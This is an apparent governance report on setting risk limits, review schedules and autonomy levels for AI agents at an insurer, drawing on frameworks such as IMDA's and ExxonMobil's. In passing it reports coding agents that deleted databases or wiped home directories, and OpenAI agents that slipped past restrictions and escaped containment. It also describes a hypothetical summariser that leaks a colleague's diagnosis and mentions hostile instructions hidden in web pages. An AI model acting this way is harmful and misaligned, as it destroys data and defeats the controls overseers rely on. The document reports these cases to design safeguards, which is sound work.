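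*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to 95% bounds for this reason and warns that they can backfire when used in later decisions. It recommends starting from an estimate based on everything already known, then updating it with the data. For the letters agent, the starting estimate might come from versions A and B.

This uses more of the evidence, but it also lets a hopeful manager choose an optimistic starting estimate. The insurer could use the upper bound when checking an agent against its limit, since that check is meant to be cautious, and a best estimate when choosing between the agent and the clerks.

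### Agents that fail together

The formulas assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely, which is often false for software. The letters agent writes 3,000 letters in about four working days. If the most likely fault is a bad template that spoils a whole day's letters, the insurer has four days of evidence rather than 3,000 independent letters. After four clean days, the exact upper bound on the share of bad days is 53%. A trial that covers fewer letters a day over several months would give much better evidence about such faults.

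Different agents can fail together too. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) points out that a group of agents using the same model may breach an institution's tolerance even when each agent looks acceptable on its own. Suppose 20 of the insurer's uses each have a 5% chance of losing €100,000 in a year. If they fail independently, the chance of losing €400,000 or more is below 2%. If they all fail when one model fails, there is a 5% chance of losing €2 million. The average yearly loss is €100,000 in both cases.

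The insurer therefore needs a separate limit for all the uses that share a model or a connection. It can find these uses by filtering the register. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) notes that buying from several suppliers doesn't spread the risk if their products rely on the same underlying model.

Buying insurance may not solve the problem either. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites an executive at the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one customer but can't easily price losses that hit many customers at once when an AI provider fails. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is more optimistic about insuring agents in general, but it considers catastrophic risk from the most advanced agents almost uninsurable on the private market.

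### New models and unfamiliar failures

An upper bound applies only to the model and the kind of work that produced the record. The letters agent needed a new record when it moved to version C, and it would need another if a flood brought in thousands of claims unlike those in its trial. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a paper on AI agents at financial institutions, proposes suspending an agent as soon as its underlying model changes and bringing it back only after new tests. That seems right for payments, but for letters, a clerk could approve each one while the new record builds up.

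An agent can also fail in a way that nobody has recorded before. *Good–Turing* estimation uses the share of observations whose type has appeared only once to estimate how likely this is. If the insurer has logged 50 near misses and 5 of them are one of a kind, the chance that the next near miss will be of a new kind is roughly 10%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers an upper bound on this chance that adjusts to how much the data vary, unlike the Good–Turing bound it uses for comparison. Its method assumes that testers see everything the agent did, and the paper leaves groups of interacting agents to future work.

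### Limits that move to fit the results

Suppose the payments agent breaches its limit with an estimated loss of €180,000 a year. The claims manager proposes a new limit of €200,000 because the agent is "performing normally". If the board agrees, the limit will only reflect what the agent already does. The manager could also bring the agent back within its limit less visibly, by counting a payment as wrong only if it is off by more than €500.

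A limit may still need to change, for example if the insurer gets better at recovering wrong payments or takes on much more business. The finance director should then record the old limit, the new one and the reason, and apply the new one only to data collected afterwards. If a limit is always slightly above last year's figure, or nobody can remember it stopping anything, someone is probably setting it to fit the results.

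### Losses too rare to measure

Suppose a fault in the letters agent could publish thousands of medical files and cost the insurer €20 million. To keep the average cost below €100,000 a year, such a leak would have to happen less than once in 200 years, or once in 40 million letters. To show this, even if staff were certain to notice a leak, the insurer would need a record of 120 million letters without one, which would take 600 years. Testing would be faster, but it would help only if the tests included whatever causes the leak, and perhaps nobody knows what that is.

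Even much less extreme targets are hard to meet and to verify. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that configure computer networks, argues that the chance of damaging an existing service should be around 1 in 100,000, and reports that no current system is close. By the rule of three, showing that an agent met that standard would take 300,000 runs without damage.

When an agent might do something dangerous in several steps, the meaning of a clean record also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) compares agents that do with agents that have to start again. Suppose an agent has to get past three barriers and has a 1 in 100 chance of passing each one. It will need about a million attempts on average if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only about 300 if it keeps its progress. A few dozen failed test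 runs would look the same in both cases.

When an agent can cause a severe loss with a single command, the insurer should limit how much damage it can do instead of estimating how often it will fail. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites coding agents that deleted company databases or wiped users' home directories this way. A long record of harmless commands would not have reduced the damage, but removing the agents' permission to delete databases would have prevented the database losses.

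The insurer can do something similar for the payments agent by letting it make at most 200 payments a day, none above €250. Even if every payment on one day is wrong, the agent can pay out at most €50,000, the single-event limit. The caps also limit it to 50,000 payments a year, so the bound of 0.2% allows for 100 wrong ones, costing at most €25,000 in money paid out. With the same record of 3,000 clean payments, the agent now meets the yearly cost limit it failed before, if it is as reliable on small payments as it was in the trial. It still doesn't meet the limit of 1 wrong payment in 10,000, which would allow only 5 a year. The insurer would need either a longer record or a separate rate limit for small payments, set before the agent starts making them. The disadvantage of the caps is that clerks still have to make at least three-quarters of the payments.

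These caps work only if someone checks the payments each evening and can stop the agent. If a fault went unnoticed for seven working days, as the error in LOG-031 did, the loss could reach €350,000. The payment system also has to enforce the caps, because the agent might not follow an instruction. The IT team can test this in an afternoon by trying to send a payment of €251, and then 201 payments in one day. They should also check whether the agent can get around the caps through another account, since OpenAI's agents found gaps in restrictions that its engineers had thought were secure.

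For private information, where a cap on money doesn't help, the insurer can limit the number of people affected. It could let the letters agent open only the claim file it is working on, with no way to search the database. One mistake could then reveal one claimant's diagnosis, which is still irreversible but much less serious than a leak of thousands of files.

### Risk scores

Some frameworks give each agent or action a risk score instead of measuring its incident rate. A score is available on the first day, before there is any record, but it depends on numbers that somebody has to choose.

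*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes scoring each action an agent takes from 0 to 100. A language model rates the action between 0 and 1 on dimensions such as privacy, consent and reversibility, and people can correct its ratings. The score is a weighted average of those ratings, multiplied by 100. In the paper's sample scheme, the system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and sends those above 60 to a person.

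In one example, an agent fills in a sign-up form on an untrusted website. It scores 58, so the agent has to confirm the email address and verify the user before it continues. At 60, the decision would have gone to a person.

An average can hide one very bad rating. If an action scores 0.1 on four of five equally weighted dimensions and 1.0 on the fifth, reversibility, its total is 28, and the sample scheme approves it automatically. Satta Chiris and Mishra also calculate how unevenly the risk is spread, and recommend reviewing outliers when the average is low. An organisation that uses the scheme should make that review compulsory.

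The AURA paper illustrates the framework with one case and doesn't compare AURA's scores with real incidents. It doesn't show that an action scoring 60 is more likely to cause harm than one scoring 30, or how much more likely.

Narayanan and Nagaraj score the whole agent. The person in charge of the business line rates the worst harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer, up to a maximum of 20. The formula is:

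Risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

The maximum score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more are in the top tier, and those below 15.2 are in the lowest. Suppose the payments agent works alone, with one tool for sending money and two for reading internal data, so its tool score is 6. Two sensible managers could easily disagree by one point about its impact. If they rate it 8, the agent scores 26.4 and is in the middle tier, but a rating of 9 brings the score to 29.4 and puts it in the top tier.

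The formula also assumes that human approval works very well. Even an agent with the maximum impact and tool scores gets only 14 points if a person approves every action, which puts it in the lowest tier. The difference between a €50 letter and a €5,000 payment, which decided the insurer's case, is also hard to express on a scale from 1 to 10.

Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that an agent can't leave the lowest tier just by having many tools. This fixes a flaw in simpler formulas, under which a harmless document indexer with 60 read-only tools can score as high as an agent that trades. But the proof doesn't show that the tiers predict harm. They chose the tool-score cap of 20 for a simulation and say that a real organisation would need to calibrate it. In the simulation, which had 17 invented agents, they made one fail, and the system blocked the six agents that depended on it. This tested how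 the system responds to a failure, but not whether high-scoring agents fail more often or do more damage.

The insurer can still use a score to decide which new agents to examine first. To find out whether it can rely on the score for more than that, the insurer could have two people score the same 20 uses separately and compare the results. After a year, it could check whether high-scoring uses had larger losses per action, counting near misses at what they would have cost. It should compare uses with similar controls, because a high-scoring agent with tight caps may lose very little.

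## Deciding how often to review

The limits in a risk tolerance help only if somebody compares them with the log in time to act. A *calendar review* takes place on a set date, whatever has happened since the last one. A *trigger review* takes place when an event suggests the old record may no longer be a good guide.

Most uses need both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when unanticipated risks come to light. A triggered review deals with a sudden change that might otherwise wait months for the next scheduled review, while a scheduled review can find slower changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of leading AI companies, warns that changes in an AI system's behaviour may be subtle or gradual, so there may be no single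 event to trigger a review.

### Choosing the triggers

| Trigger | Example for the letters agent |
|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces version B with version C |
| New tool | The agent can search the web |
| New permission | The agent may correct a claimant's address |
| New data source | The agent starts reading doctors' reports |
| New user group | Another department uses it to write to brokers |
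| Breached tolerance | More than 1.5 letters in 10,000 state the wrong amount |
| Severe near miss | A clerk stops a draft that contains another claimant's diagnosis |

A change in the law is also a reason to review. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, the law firm CMS's summary of a standard on AI impact assessments, lists a change in legal context as a reason for a new assessment.

If the insurer knows about a change in advance, it should hold the review before the change takes effect. With two weeks' notice of version C, staff can test it on old claims before it writes to anyone. The IT system can open some reviews automatically, for example whenever someone gives an agent's credential a new permission. Software is less likely to detect that another department has started using the agent, so the owner has to report that.

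Too many triggers would overwhelm the reviewers. If 30 of the insurer's uses shared a model that the supplier updated every month, a four-hour review of each use after each update would take 1,440 hours a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* advises auditors not to over-react to changes, and says the field still has to agree on which changes are material.

OMB's April 2025 memorandum usefully defines a significant modification as one that alters the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A new model might meet that definition, but a new letterhead would not. The insurer could test each new version once for all 30 uses, then re-examine only the high-risk uses individually.

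### Working out the interval

For the letters agent, a serious error is one that could mislead a claimant and that the nightly comparison with payment records can't find, such as a wrong appeal deadline. Suppose the rate of serious errors rises from 1 in 1,000 letters to 1 in 100 just after a review. At 4,000 letters a week, the agent now sends 40 letters with serious errors each week instead of 4.

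| Time until the next review | Bad letters sent | Cost at €50 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40 | €2,000 |
| 4 weeks | 160 | €8,000 |
| 13 weeks | 520 | €26,000 |
| 52 weeks | 2,080 | €104,000 |

With a yearly review, this one fault could use up the agent's whole €100,000 limit before anyone checked. If faults start at random times, the average harm is about half the figure in the table. But the agent keeps sending letters while staff collect figures and reach a decision, and two weeks of that would add 80 bad letters.

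To choose an interval, the insurer can decide how many bad letters it would accept from one unnoticed fault, then divide by the number a plausible fault would cause each week. If it would accept 200 and a fault would cause 40 a week, the limit is five weeks. It could then review the agent every four weeks and have one week to act.

The same method gives a very different answer for the payments agent. Without caps, an error rate of 1 in 100 would mean about 40 wrong payments a week, each costing €5,000. The agent would reach its €50,000 limit for a single fault after ten wrong payments, in less than two working days. No committee can meet that often, so the insurer needs caps and daily checks to contain the loss, and a monthly review to make sure both still work.

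### What a sample can detect

A four-weekly review limits the damage only if it finds the fault. Suppose auditors read 100 randomly chosen letters each week, or 400 between reviews. They should expect about 0.4 serious errors at the old rate and 4 at the new one. The insurer has to decide how many findings should trigger a closer look:

| Serious errors found in 400 letters | Chance at the old rate | Chance at the new rate |
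|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 33% | 98% |
| 2 or more | 6% | 91% |
| 3 or more | 1% | 76% |

Two errors is a usable trigger. At the new rate, the chance of finding at least two is about 0.91. This is 1 minus the chances of finding none (0.99⁴⁰⁰) and exactly one (400 × 0.01 × 0.99³⁹⁹).

With 13 four-week periods in a year, a trigger of two would produce slightly less than one false alarm a year, while a trigger of one would produce about four. If the error rate jumps only once every two years, roughly two alarms in three will be false even with a trigger of two. The auditors should therefore respond to an alarm by reading more letters. In another 1,000, they would expect 1 serious error at the old rate and 10 at the new one. If they count five or more as confirmation, they will wrongly confirm a fault less than 1% of the time and miss a real one about 3% of the time.

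The auditors can also keep a running total of errors and check it every week instead of waiting for the review. At the new rate, they have a 26% chance of having found two or more errors after one week, 60% after two and 80% after three. They should draw letters from every working day, because a sample taken only on Mondays would miss a fault that affected only Thursday's letters.

These percentages hold only if auditors spot every serious error in the letters they read. If they spot only 60%, as the clerks did in the test with planted errors, their chance of finding two or more in 400 letters falls from 91% to 69%.

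### Counting the work

Suppose 80 of the insurer's approved uses are live:

| Risk class | Uses | Reviews of each per year | Hours per review | Total hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 12 | 8 | 768 |
| Medium | 24 | 4 | 4 | 384 |
| Low | 48 | 1 | 1 | 48 |
| All | 80 | | | 1,200 |

If a full-time employee works about 1,600 hours a year, this schedule takes three-quarters of one person's time. Reviewing all 80 uses for eight hours every month would take 7,680 hours a year, or nearly five full-time employees. The 48 low-risk uses would account for 4,608 of those hours, many of them spent on tools such as the meeting summariser.

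The 1,200 hours exclude trigger reviews and time spent reading sampled letters. Auditing 100 letters a week at three minutes each takes another 260 hours a year.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a similar approach among internal auditors, who concentrate on the areas where the most risk remains after controls instead of covering everything in rotation. But a use wrongly classed as low-risk may then get only an hour's attention a year. The insurer could pick five low-risk uses at random each year and give each a full eight-hour review, which would take only 40 hours in total.

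Consultants have suggested how many uses need the most attention. Mills, Bickford and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model*, an article from Boston Consulting Group (BCG), sort proposed uses into four tiers:

- **Self-service:** at least 75% of proposals could go ahead under standard precautions, without waiting for approval.
- **Trust but verify:** up to 20% carry familiar risks and need only a quick review of what is different this time.
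- **Strategic review:** 5% to 15% carry high or novel risks and need a full review by specialists from several departments.
- **Prohibited:** some uses carry more risk than the organisation will accept.

These percentages are a consultancy's estimates, and the article gives no data for them. They also describe the first review of a proposal, so they don't show how often to review it again. BCG expects fewer proposals to need the fullest review as a company builds up proven safeguards.

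The US government's figures are similar. Agencies labelled 445 of the 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory high-impact, or 12%. AI Analytics counts another 110 that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then ruled out, and including them would raise the share to 15%. The comparison with BCG's range is loose, because BCG would also send unfamiliar uses for full review. The insurer's 8 in 80 is within that range, but the insurer shouldn't treat the range as a quota. The top of the range is 12 of its 80 uses, so a quota would exclude a thirteenth high-risk use from full review, however dangerous it was.

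### Official schedules

Official rules mostly require organisations to plan their reviews but let them choose the interval. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, lists deciding how often to hold periodic reviews as one of the organisation's own tasks.

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) requires risk assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur". It also requires internal audits and a review by top management at planned intervals. The management review must cover trends in monitoring and audit results and what happened to the actions from earlier reviews, and it must result in decisions. But the review is of the organisation's whole system for managing AI, so the insurer's directors could hold one every year without looking closely at the letters agent.

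US bank regulators have moved away from a fixed interval. Their 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, though before it was replaced the OCC said that it did not require community banks, which are generally small and local, to validate their models annually. Under the April 2026 replacement from the Federal Reserve and its partners, the timing and frequency of validation vary with a model's purpose and method, how often and how much it changes, and the limits of the data. The new guidance, which doesn't cover agents, lets a bank spend more time on its riskiest models, but a bank that wants to review less can also use it as an excuse.

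Agencies must update the federal AI inventory at least once a year. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports that the original deadline for their 2025 lists, 4 November, fell during a government shutdown. OMB later moved it to 22 December. The combined inventory came out on 14 April 2026, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). An entry submitted on the December deadline was therefore 16 weeks old when it was published, and the insurer's agent could write 64,000 letters in that time.

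Agencies can keep their own lists more current. The Environmental Protection Agency first published its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) on 10 February and had posted a newer file by 4 May. Even an up-to-date list doesn't show whether a system works well. For high-impact uses, the OMB memorandum separately requires a schedule of reassessments, another reassessment after significant modifications, and periodic human review where feasible. Agencies set the intervals themselves, except that each agency's chief AI officer must confirm every year that any waiver of a safeguard is still valid.

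### Reviews that change nothing

Reviewers can meet every deadline and still learn nothing, particularly if they only have to report whether they did the work. Most of OMB's risk questions for deployed high-impact uses are multiple choice, such as whether an agency has carried out testing or an independent review. An agency whose tests found two faults could give the same answer as one whose tests found 200. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* also criticizes how short the descriptions of uses are, typically a single sentence.

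Deadlines are much less effective if organisations routinely extend them. In 2024, according to the CIO Council, 206 of the 227 federal AI uses that affected people's rights or safety got up to an extra year to meet the required safeguards. Independent evaluation was among the requirements that agencies most often asked to postpone. OMB examined the agencies' reasons, so the extensions may have been justified, but they let agencies keep running those uses before every safeguard was in place.

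*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving assurance an expiry date, or downgrading it automatically after a material change. The insurer could do the same with permissions. If the owner of an AI use that runs without human approval is more than two weeks late with a review, a clerk would go back to approving the AI's actions until the review takes place.

The choice of reviewer matters as well. OMB requires a reviewer who was not involved in developing the system, and whoever signs to accept the risk must see that reviewer's comments. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, reviewers also need relevant expertise and enough standing to get changes made. A junior analyst might see that the letters agent is failing but be unable to persuade the claims manager to stop it. Reviewers also need to see the letters themselves. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* points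 out that auditors without access to operational records can assess how a control is designed, but not whether it works.

A useful record of a review might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use and date | CL-014, settlement letters; 22 June |
| Reason | Four-weekly calendar review |
| Reviewer | Head of complaints, who had no part in building or running the agent |
| Exposure since last review | 16,000 letters, all under version B |
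| Findings | Two serious errors in 400 audited letters; both gave the wrong appeal deadline, and a clerk had approved both |
| Unfinished actions | The IT team has not found the cause of near miss LOG-034 |
| Expected changes | The supplier will replace version B with version C on 6 July |
| Decision | Clerks continue to approve every letter; auditors read 1,000 more by 1 July |
| What would change it | With five or more serious errors in the 1,000, the claims manager stops the agent |
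| Next review | 3 July, before version C starts |

Before seeing the new figures, the head of complaints has set the threshold for stopping the agent, as with a risk tolerance. The record also lists specific things for the next reviewer to check, such as whether the IT team has found the cause of the near miss.

If a year of reviews leads to no changes, the agent may be working well or the reviewers may have stopped looking carefully. The insurer can find out which by planting a few errors in the next audit sample.

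## Choosing the permitted autonomy of a use

At the June review of the letters agent, the head of complaints decided that clerks should keep approving every letter. The insurer could instead let the agent send routine letters by itself, or only let it suggest wording to clerks. To choose well, the insurer has to consider both how good the agent is and what a mistake would lead to under each arrangement.

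How much autonomy to permit should depend on what an agent's mistakes cost as well as on its ability. The letters agent and the payments agent had equally clean records, but only the letters agent was within its yearly cost limit, because its mistakes cost far less.

### Rating ability and permission separately

ExxonMobil's framework, which Zheng and colleagues described in July 2026, rates ability from C1 to C5 and permission from A1 to A5:

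| Level | Ability: what the system can do | Permission: what the system may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give a result when someone calls it, such as recognising a pattern | Do one limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, which people carry out themselves |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that people define | Carry out tasks of several steps under supervision |
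| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt to changes | Make and carry out decisions under policies that people set beforehand |

The ability rating limits the permission level, so a C3 system can have permission A3 at most. Reviewers start at the highest level the rating allows and go down one level at a time until the risk is acceptable. Nearly every application is acceptable at A1, where a person starts each task and can correct the result. If even A1 is too risky, the company has to redesign the system before using it. When several agents work together, reviewers rate the whole group, because agents that can each do only one task may be able to pursue a goal together.

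The procedure finds the most autonomy the organisation can accept, which may be more than it needs. If an agent drafts three letters a week for a lawyer who would read them anyway, letting it send them saves almost nothing. The procedure also leaves the hardest judgement, whether the risk is acceptable, to each organisation's own method. ExxonMobil uses a questionnaire it already had, and the insurer could use its risk tolerance.

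Level A3 is broad enough to cover both actions that a person approves and unapproved actions that staff can reverse or whose harm they can otherwise reduce. The letters agent could therefore be at A3 whether a clerk approved every letter or the agent sent letters alone and staff corrected the bad ones. Those arrangements are very different for the insurer. Its register is clearer because it states the permission in words: "A clerk approves every letter".

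### Two systems at ExxonMobil

One of the company's systems repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When someone asks it to do this, one agent locates the gaps, another reads the logs to work out the cause, and a third starts a job to fill in the missing data. The other system advises engineers who run oil and gas wells and have to review about 20,000 free-text field reports a year. It searches databases and operating procedures, interprets drawings, and calculates what size equipment a well needs.

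| | Data-repair system | Oil-field adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | C4, because it plans a chain of steps from a goal | C3, because it completes tasks that engineers define |
| Permission | A3: a person monitors it and approves consequential repairs | A2: engineers make every decision and take every action |
| Can staff verify the output? | Yes, against data they know to be correct | Not independently, because it often takes an engineer's judgement |
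| Can staff reverse the action? | Yes, they can reverse a repair | Mostly not, for example once equipment is down a well |
| Main danger | Corrupted data in other systems | Injury to staff or damage to expensive equipment |

The data-repair system could work at A4, but an unsupervised repair might corrupt data that other systems use, or lower its quality without anyone noticing. The company counts on staff to check repairs and reverse bad ones, but they may not be able to recall a report that somebody has already based on a bad repair. Zheng and colleagues say that the system would also work at A2, where it recommends repairs and people run them.

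The adviser is less able and is also allowed less autonomy. Its mistakes are serious because of the physical danger, and they are hard to catch without an independent check. Of the adviser's three disadvantages, the company expects only the lack of a check to improve. As automatic checks get better, the company may let the adviser carry out some small, reversible tasks at A3.

Agents also tend to be better at tasks whose results are easy to check. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, agents do well at programming partly because software can check the output and errors surface quickly. They struggle more in fields such as law, where a qualified person has to judge the answer. The report also distinguishes being able to do a task from doing it consistently. A C4 rating doesn't show how often a system fails, so the insurer would still need its incident log.

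All six authors work for ExxonMobil and describe their employer's systems. They give no error rates or incident counts for either system and leave evaluation of the framework to future work. The two cases are good evidence of how a large company reasons about how much autonomy to permit, but they don't show that it chose the right levels.

### What other scales measure

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role of the agent's user:

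1. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point.
3. A consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent does most of the work.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential.
5. An observer can watch the agent and switch it off, but nothing else.

This scale measures how much the user takes part and deliberately leaves out what the agent can reach. An agent that does calculations all day without supervision has high autonomy, even if a calculator is its only tool. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adapts these five levels and adds a separate five-level scale for the agent's reach. It also notes that the law can limit both autonomy and reach, by keeping an agent away from certain data or by reserving a decision for a person.

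Gartner's four levels, from read-only agents to those that act alone, combine what an agent can touch with how closely people supervise it. The same system can therefore have very different positions on the three scales:

| Scale | What it measures | Google's Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report | Letters agent, with a clerk approving every letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExxonMobil's permission levels | How much authority the organisation hands over | Probably 2 of 5, because it only informs people | 3 of 5 |
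| Feng and colleagues' user roles | How much the user takes part | 3 of 5, because it plans and does most of the work | Probably 4 of 5, because the clerk only approves |
| Gartner's levels | A mixture of access and supervision | Probably the lowest, because it only reads | Above the lowest, because it sends letters |

Only the 3 for Deep Research comes from the people who created the scale. The other placements apply the published descriptions, and some are open to dispute. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists four kinds of human involvement and cites the user-role scale as its source. But it puts a person who approves every step at the low-autonomy end of the list. That would place the letters agent at the bottom, although on the user-role scale its clerk looks much more like an approver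 than an operator. "Level 4" in a register is therefore almost meaningless unless the entry also names the scale.

Suppliers' descriptions can be just as ambiguous. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance. A supplier that calls its product "highly autonomous" in this sense is describing an ability, so the insurer still has to decide what to permit. Feng and colleagues also count other AI agents as possible users, so an agent with an "approver" may not have a person checking its work.

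They propose *autonomy certificates* to make such claims easier to check. A developer would give an independent body a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent will operate at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The body would test the agent and issue a certificate for that model, set of tools and working environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of those changed.

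A certificate could help the insurer compare products, but it wouldn't show which level is safe for claims letters. In the proposed test, testers first run the agent without help, then increase the help until it reaches a pass mark, and set its level by the least help it needed. That is close to a measure of ability, but it doesn't show whether the agent can exceed its certified level, which is mainly what a buyer would want to know.

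### A test for low-risk uses

The insurer doesn't have time to study all 80 of its live uses as closely as it does the payments agent. It can treat a use as low-risk, and let it run without approval, if mistakes are minor, visible, reversible and confined, and if the system's permissions enforce those limits. The use has to meet all five conditions because a minor mistake that nobody notices can happen thousands of times, and a visible one may be impossible to undo.

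Here is the test for an agent that sorts claims into folders, for the letters agent without a clerk, and for the payments agent without caps:

| Condition | Folder agent | Letters agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap: the worst plausible mistake costs under €100 | Yes | No, because a stranger could receive a diagnosis | No, a wrong payment costs €5,000 |
| Visible: staff or software notice nine mistakes in ten within a day | Yes, because clerks open the folders daily | Only wrong amounts | No, staff detect about half |
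| Reversible: staff can fully undo it within two days | Yes | Not if it reveals private details | Only if the recipient returns the money |
| Confined: it affects one file and sets off nothing else | Yes | No, a bad template could spoil 800 letters in a day | No |
| Enforced: the IT team has tried to exceed the limits and failed | Yes, if the agent can't send or delete anything | Not yet | Not yet |

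The insurer chose these thresholds itself, and another organisation might reasonably accept a €500 mistake. A use that fails the test may still be acceptable, but it needs either a person's approval or the kind of evidence the insurer collected when it compared incident rates with its limits.

The insurer can also redesign a use so that part of it passes. Letters that only acknowledge a claim contain no amounts, deadlines or medical details. The insurer could register them as a separate use, with a credential that gives the agent access only to a name, an address and a claim number. A misdirected letter would still reveal that someone had made a claim, which may be trivial for a cracked windscreen but not for a psychiatric hospital stay. The agent could acknowledge motor claims on its own and leave health claims to a clerk.

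For the payments agent, a cap of €250 limits the loss from each mistake but doesn't make the mistake reversible. If the agent could only credit small refunds against a customer's next premium, staff could correct a mistake before the bill went out. Caps and careful design can make a use acceptable even when it is not low-risk.

### Harmless-looking uses with access to sensitive data

The insurer's meeting summariser passes the test if it can only give a draft to the organiser. Suppose someone then lets it email the summary to everyone invited and search the shared drive so that it can explain project names. At one meeting, a manager mentions a colleague's long absence. The summariser finds the diagnosis in the colleague's personnel file, adds it to the summary as background, and emails the summary to 12 people, including an outside supplier.

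The agent may have had permission for each step. Looking something up and emailing a summary are each usually fine, but emailing what it found in a personnel file is not. A permission system that checks each action separately could allow both the lookup and the email. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that how a step should be governed depends on what happened before it.

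*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that every action an agent takes should pass through a point where software can block it, and that an agent should have no more authority than whoever delegates to it. IMDA has a similar rule of thumb for the person who authorises an agent. This limit on authority would stop the summariser from opening personnel files for a team leader who can't open them, but it wouldn't help if the organiser were the head of personnel, who can. The insurer therefore also needs a rule about combinations of actions, such as blocking all outgoing messages once an agent has opened a restricted file.

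In a case study that IMDA published in May 2026, the automation company Dayos describes scoring each type of IT support ticket by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its support agent handles about 60% of tickets with no engineer involved. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer audits some of the automated tickets every two weeks.

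This is a sensible way to give one agent several levels of permission. But Dayos counts password resets and access requests as "fully reversible", which is doubtful. An administrator can cancel someone's access in a minute, but that person will still know what they have read. Resetting a password might be low-risk for a test account but not for the payroll system. Dayos says replacing its old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licences, but the case study has no error rates, and Dayos makes the platform the agent runs on.

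### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government announced IMDA's framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. The framework recommends assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly.

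IMDA divides risk into the impact of a failure and its likelihood. The impact depends on how much error the work can tolerate, whether the agent can reach sensitive data or outside systems, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether staff can undo its actions. The likelihood rises with the complexity of the task, the agent's freedom to choose its own steps, and its exposure to untrusted material, such as web pages that might contain hostile instructions.

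An organisation can therefore reduce risk without reducing autonomy. If the letters agent could open only one claim file at a time, it might be safer sending letters without a clerk than it is now, with a tired clerk and access to the whole database. IMDA recommends giving each agent the fewest tools and the least data it needs, having it follow a set procedure where possible, and preparing a way to take it offline. It also recommends introducing agents gradually, for example starting with experienced users or lower-risk internal systems. The organisation then has to decide whether it can tolerate the remaining risk.

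IMDA suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as making payments and sending communications, and unusual behaviour. It says only that the actions needing approval "can include" these, and it concedes that continuous human oversight of every agent is impractical at scale. Requiring approval for all of them would stop both of the insurer's agents from ever working alone. At three minutes a letter, approving 200,000 letters a year would take 10,000 hours, the work of more than six full-time clerks. The insurer could reasonably treat approval as the default for everything on IMDA's list and require evidence before making an exception.

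The framework has no scoring formula or thresholds, so two organisations could consider the same factors and choose different permissions. That makes it adaptable, but an auditor can't use it alone to show that a choice was wrong.

The May version is clearer that limits enforced by software are preferable to instructions in an agent's prompt. One of its examples is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that states which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and how much it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action and blocks anything outside those limits. The agent never sees salaries or bank details.

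The insurer's payments agent could use a similar credential. A cap on the total paid would limit the loss, but wouldn't by itself reveal that two people had received each other's money. Terminal 3 sells this kind of protection, and the case study doesn't include results.

### Whether any agent should be fully autonomous

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed*, that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control. If this is right, an organisation should never allow the top level of these scales, however good its records are.

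Feng and colleagues partly agree. They say that the risks of a level 5 agent, which a user can only watch or switch off, may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They suggest two possible exceptions. The first is work so complex that a person's involvement makes the result worse, which an organisation would have to demonstrate for the particular task. The second is a closed environment, where the agent's actions can't affect anything outside. The second exception is weaker than it was in 2025, because OpenAI's agents have since escaped from environments meant to contain them.

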